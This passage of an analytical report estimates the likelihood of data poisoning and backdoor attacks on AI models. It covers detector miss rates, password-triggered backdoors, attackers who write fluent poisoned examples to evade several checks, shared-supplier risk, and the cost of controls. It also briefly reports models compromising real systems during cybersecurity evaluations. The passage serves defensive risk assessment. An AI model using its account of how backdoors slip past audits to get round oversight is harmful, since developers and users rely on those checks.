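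However, states have other ways to keep their access. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator linked to Russian espionage registered its own devices in victims' accounts. It also used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected the malware. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly to steal information, and poisoning a model would have been a roundabout way to steal it.

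This premise therefore justifies a low estimate for attackers who want money or data quickly. It applies much less to people who want to influence a model's answers, or whose only access is a customer account. Poisoning will also become more attractive relative to other attacks if companies fix the software flaws and credential leaks that attackers now rely on.

### Controls and tests would catch it

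Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first. The defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model, and adapt. A company that keeps its data can also rescan it with better detectors later, when the attacker can no longer change the examples.

In tests, however, the auditing agent described earlier missed more than 40% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, even with all its tools. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the trained model sometimes caught an attack that had got past their data filters, but the audits did worse when the planted preference appeared only after a password.

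Hershkovitz goes further and writes that the best detectors perform only slightly better than chance at realistic poison rates. That is too sweeping, because how well a detector works depends heavily on what the attacker planted. The memorandum's source for this claim is a study of poisoned code generators, and other detectors, such as GradSentry, have done far better on other attacks.

Using several checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each miss half of all attacks would together miss 12.5% if their errors were independent. But if all three look for odd text, an attacker who writes fluent examples will probably get past all of them, and the combined miss rate will stay close to 50%.

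Detection also depends on companies running the checks. Hershkovitz explains that many organisations accept some risk of poisoning because strict filtering is expensive, slows development and discards good data. When companies rarely look for poison, the existence of a suitable published detector shouldn't lower the estimated likelihood much.

The premise is reasonable for crude attacks, and for a developer that has the data, a clean base model and people to investigate alarms. But assuming that only half of careful attacks would get through may be optimistic for a company that measures nothing but ticket accuracy.

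### Few cases have come to light

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are unlikely if most would stay hidden, as calculated in the previous section. A recent case of data theft shows that discovery can depend on whether anyone is looking. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to such firms, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its "zero data retention" category.

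*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a trap that researchers at the security company Dragos set for this kind of theft. Between July and November, they sent roughly two million prompts containing unique web links and decoy credentials to widely used AI services. They watched for anyone who used the links or credentials, and found that strangers did. Without the decoys, a customer would have had little reason to suspect that anyone else had read the prompts.

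A similar trap is hard to set for a backdoor. A thief has to use a stolen credential to benefit from it, so a decoy credential raises an alarm when the thief tries it. But an attacker who uses a backdoor in a support desk's model sends a message that looks like an ordinary ticket.

Hidden theft is not evidence of hidden poisoning, though. Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents on public model repositories to state-aligned contractors and companies. But the memorandum's representative cases are Tay, the work on Wikipedia and LAION, the Pravda network and a research study on warfarin dosing, and none is an attack on a model repository. Without checkable details, the claim is a weak reason to raise an estimate.

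So the clean record supports a low rating for conspicuous attacks, which people would probably have noticed. It reveals little about quiet ones.

### Multiplying the steps

The premises can be turned into a rough estimate by giving each step a probability, on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. These figures are invented:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
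|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts an attack within the year | 5% | 5% |
| The poisoned data gets in | 20% | 1% |
| It passes the checks | 50% | 0.5% |
| It works as intended | 30% | 0.15% |

One organisation therefore has a 0.15% chance of a successful attack in a year, or about one in 667. But 10,000 such organisations would have about 15 cases a year. A manager at one company could reasonably call the risk low, while a regulator responsible for all 10,000 should expect cases every year.

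If the poisoned data got in 80% of the time instead of 20%, perhaps because the organisations trained on customers' messages, the risk would rise to 0.6% and the total to 60 cases, even if the number of attackers and their skill stayed the same.

The 5% chance of an attempt is the hardest figure to estimate because it depends on people's intentions, which a company can't measure in its own systems. It also has the most room to rise. It could be up to 20 times as high before reaching 100%, while the chance of passing the checks can at most double. It could also be far lower, since nobody knows how many people try.

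Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. If each of the four figures could be double or half its stated value, the result could range from 0.009% to 2.4%. The chain is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for producing a single number.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a skilled attacker:

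| | Data gets in | Passes the checks | Works as intended | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | 80% | 90% | 80% | 57.6% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 46% | 24% | 1.4% |
| Average over all attempts | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7.1% |

The average for each step is the same as before, to the nearest percentage point. But 7.1% of attempts now succeed instead of 3%, and the yearly risk is about 0.35%. Most of the successful attacks come from the few skilled attackers, so an assessor who considers only amateurs will miss most of the risk.

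### When organisations share a supplier

The average of 15 cases a year holds whether or not the organisations' risks are independent, but the pattern of cases depends on whether they are. Suppose the only danger comes from shared base models. The 10,000 organisations use ten models, with 1,000 organisations on each, and each model has a 0.15% chance per year of carrying a working, undetected backdoor.

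| | Separate attacks | Ten shared base models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims a year | 15 | 15 |
| Chance of at least one victim in a year | Over 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Victims when an attack succeeds | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a victim | Practically zero | 86% |

The risk to each organisation is the same in both columns. But with shared models, ten years without a case would be the most likely outcome, so such a record would be even weaker evidence that attacks are unlikely than it seems. The same reasoning applies to shared datasets, labelling firms and training packages.

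A failure at a shared supplier has already affected several leading developers, though it didn't involve poisoning. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems while Irregular was testing them for cybersecurity risks. The company attributed all three incidents to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and wouldn't say whether the flaw had affected other clients. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of such an incident, the chance of all three having one would be one in a million, but with a common cause it could be close to 1%.

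Sharing a base model can change the risk of poisoning as well as its pattern. A popular model is a more valuable target, so more people may try to poison it. But more people also examine it, and its developer can usually afford better controls than its users can. An organisation that uses such a model has to add the risk it inherits to the risk from its own data. If each is 0.15%, the total is about 0.3%.

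Ziosi and colleagues list interdependencies like these among the unsolved problems in modelling AI risk. An assessor can still start by asking which suppliers many of the organisations share.

### Three different settings

A single rating for "model poisoning" covers very different situations:

| | Frontier laboratory | Firm that tunes an official open model on private data | Service that retrains automatically on user input |
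|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Probably constant | Probably rare | Probably frequent, but mostly crude |
| Who can add data | Anyone, through web text; contractors, through feedback | Staff and suppliers | Any user |
| When the attacker can test | After a release | Seldom, if the model is for internal use | After every update |
| Likely checks | Several layers, with specialist staff | Often only a test of accuracy | Automatic filters, with little time for review |
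| Who is harmed | Very many users, and companies that build on the model | Mainly the firm and its customers | The service's users |

For a frontier laboratory, the first steps in the chain give little protection. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can create web text that ends up in training data, and the activists behind Poison Fountain are openly trying to corrupt it. The laboratory therefore has to rely on its filters, later training and tests. Even if these stop 999 attempts in 1,000, 50 independent attempts in a year would give a 4.9% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance that a capable backdoor survives all the training and escapes notice may still be low, but the chance that some poisoned text gets into the training data is not.

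A "low" likelihood rating best fits a firm that downloads an official model and tunes it on documents its own staff wrote. Few outsiders can reach that data or have a reason to try. The main remaining risks are the base model, purchased data, software packages and insiders. The rating no longer holds if an employee replaces the official model with a stranger's modified copy, because the stranger could have thoroughly tested a backdoor before publishing it.

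A blanket rating of "low" likelihood for all kinds of poisoning is hard to defend for a service that retrains automatically on data from its users, because an attacker needs only an account and can check the result after each update. Spammers have already tried this against Gmail. But users who can only send messages and rate replies have limited control over what the model learns, so a precise hidden backdoor may still be unlikely even if attempts to skew the model are common.

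The support company falls between the firm with private data and the automatic service. It stores its archive privately and retrains only once a month, but its customers write most of the tickets and give all of the ratings. It would do better to estimate the likelihood of each attack route separately than to look for one overall figure. It might judge a swapped checkpoint unlikely and a campaign of dishonest customer ratings more likely.

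### Controls for an unlikely attack

A low probability doesn't settle whether a control is worth its cost. The calculation also needs the loss and the share of the risk that the control removes:

- yearly value of a control = probability × loss × share of the risk removed

With a probability of 0.15% and a loss of $2 million, the expected loss is $3,000 a year, so a control that halves the risk is worth up to $1,500 a year. Recording a hash of the tested checkpoint or limiting the number of ratings per account could easily cost less than that. A $50,000 audit would not pay for itself even at 2.4%, the pessimistic end of the range, where halving the risk would be worth $24,000 a year.

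A bank whose payment agent could lose $200 million would reach a different conclusion. At the same 0.15% annual probability, its expected loss is $300,000 a year, and an audit that halved the risk would be worth three times its price. The rating is "low" in both cases, so neither organisation can decide how much to spend from the rating alone.

Expected loss can also understate what a control is worth. If a $2 million loss would bankrupt the support company, the company may sensibly pay more than the expected loss for protection, as people do when they buy insurance.

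Ziosi and colleagues describe a safety engineering approach to such cases. It sorts risks into three groups: those that nothing can justify, those an organisation should reduce where "reasonably practicable", and those low enough to accept without further action. They also note that European guidance for developers of general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin in case the assessment is wrong or safeguards don't work as expected. An unlikely attack that would cause a very large loss would often belong in the middle group. The organisation should then take the inexpensive precautions even though it doesn't expect an attack, and should be able to explain why it rejected the expensive ones.

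Some precautions against poisoning also protect against the attacks that criminals currently prefer. Limiting who can write to the ticket archive makes both poisoning and data theft harder. Installing software updates promptly closes flaws that an intruder might use to reach the checkpoint store, and checks on suppliers reduce the risk of an ordinary breach. The support company could justify much of this spending without estimating how likely poisoning is. It needs that estimate mainly for controls that address only poisoning, such as backdoor scans and searches for poisoned examples.
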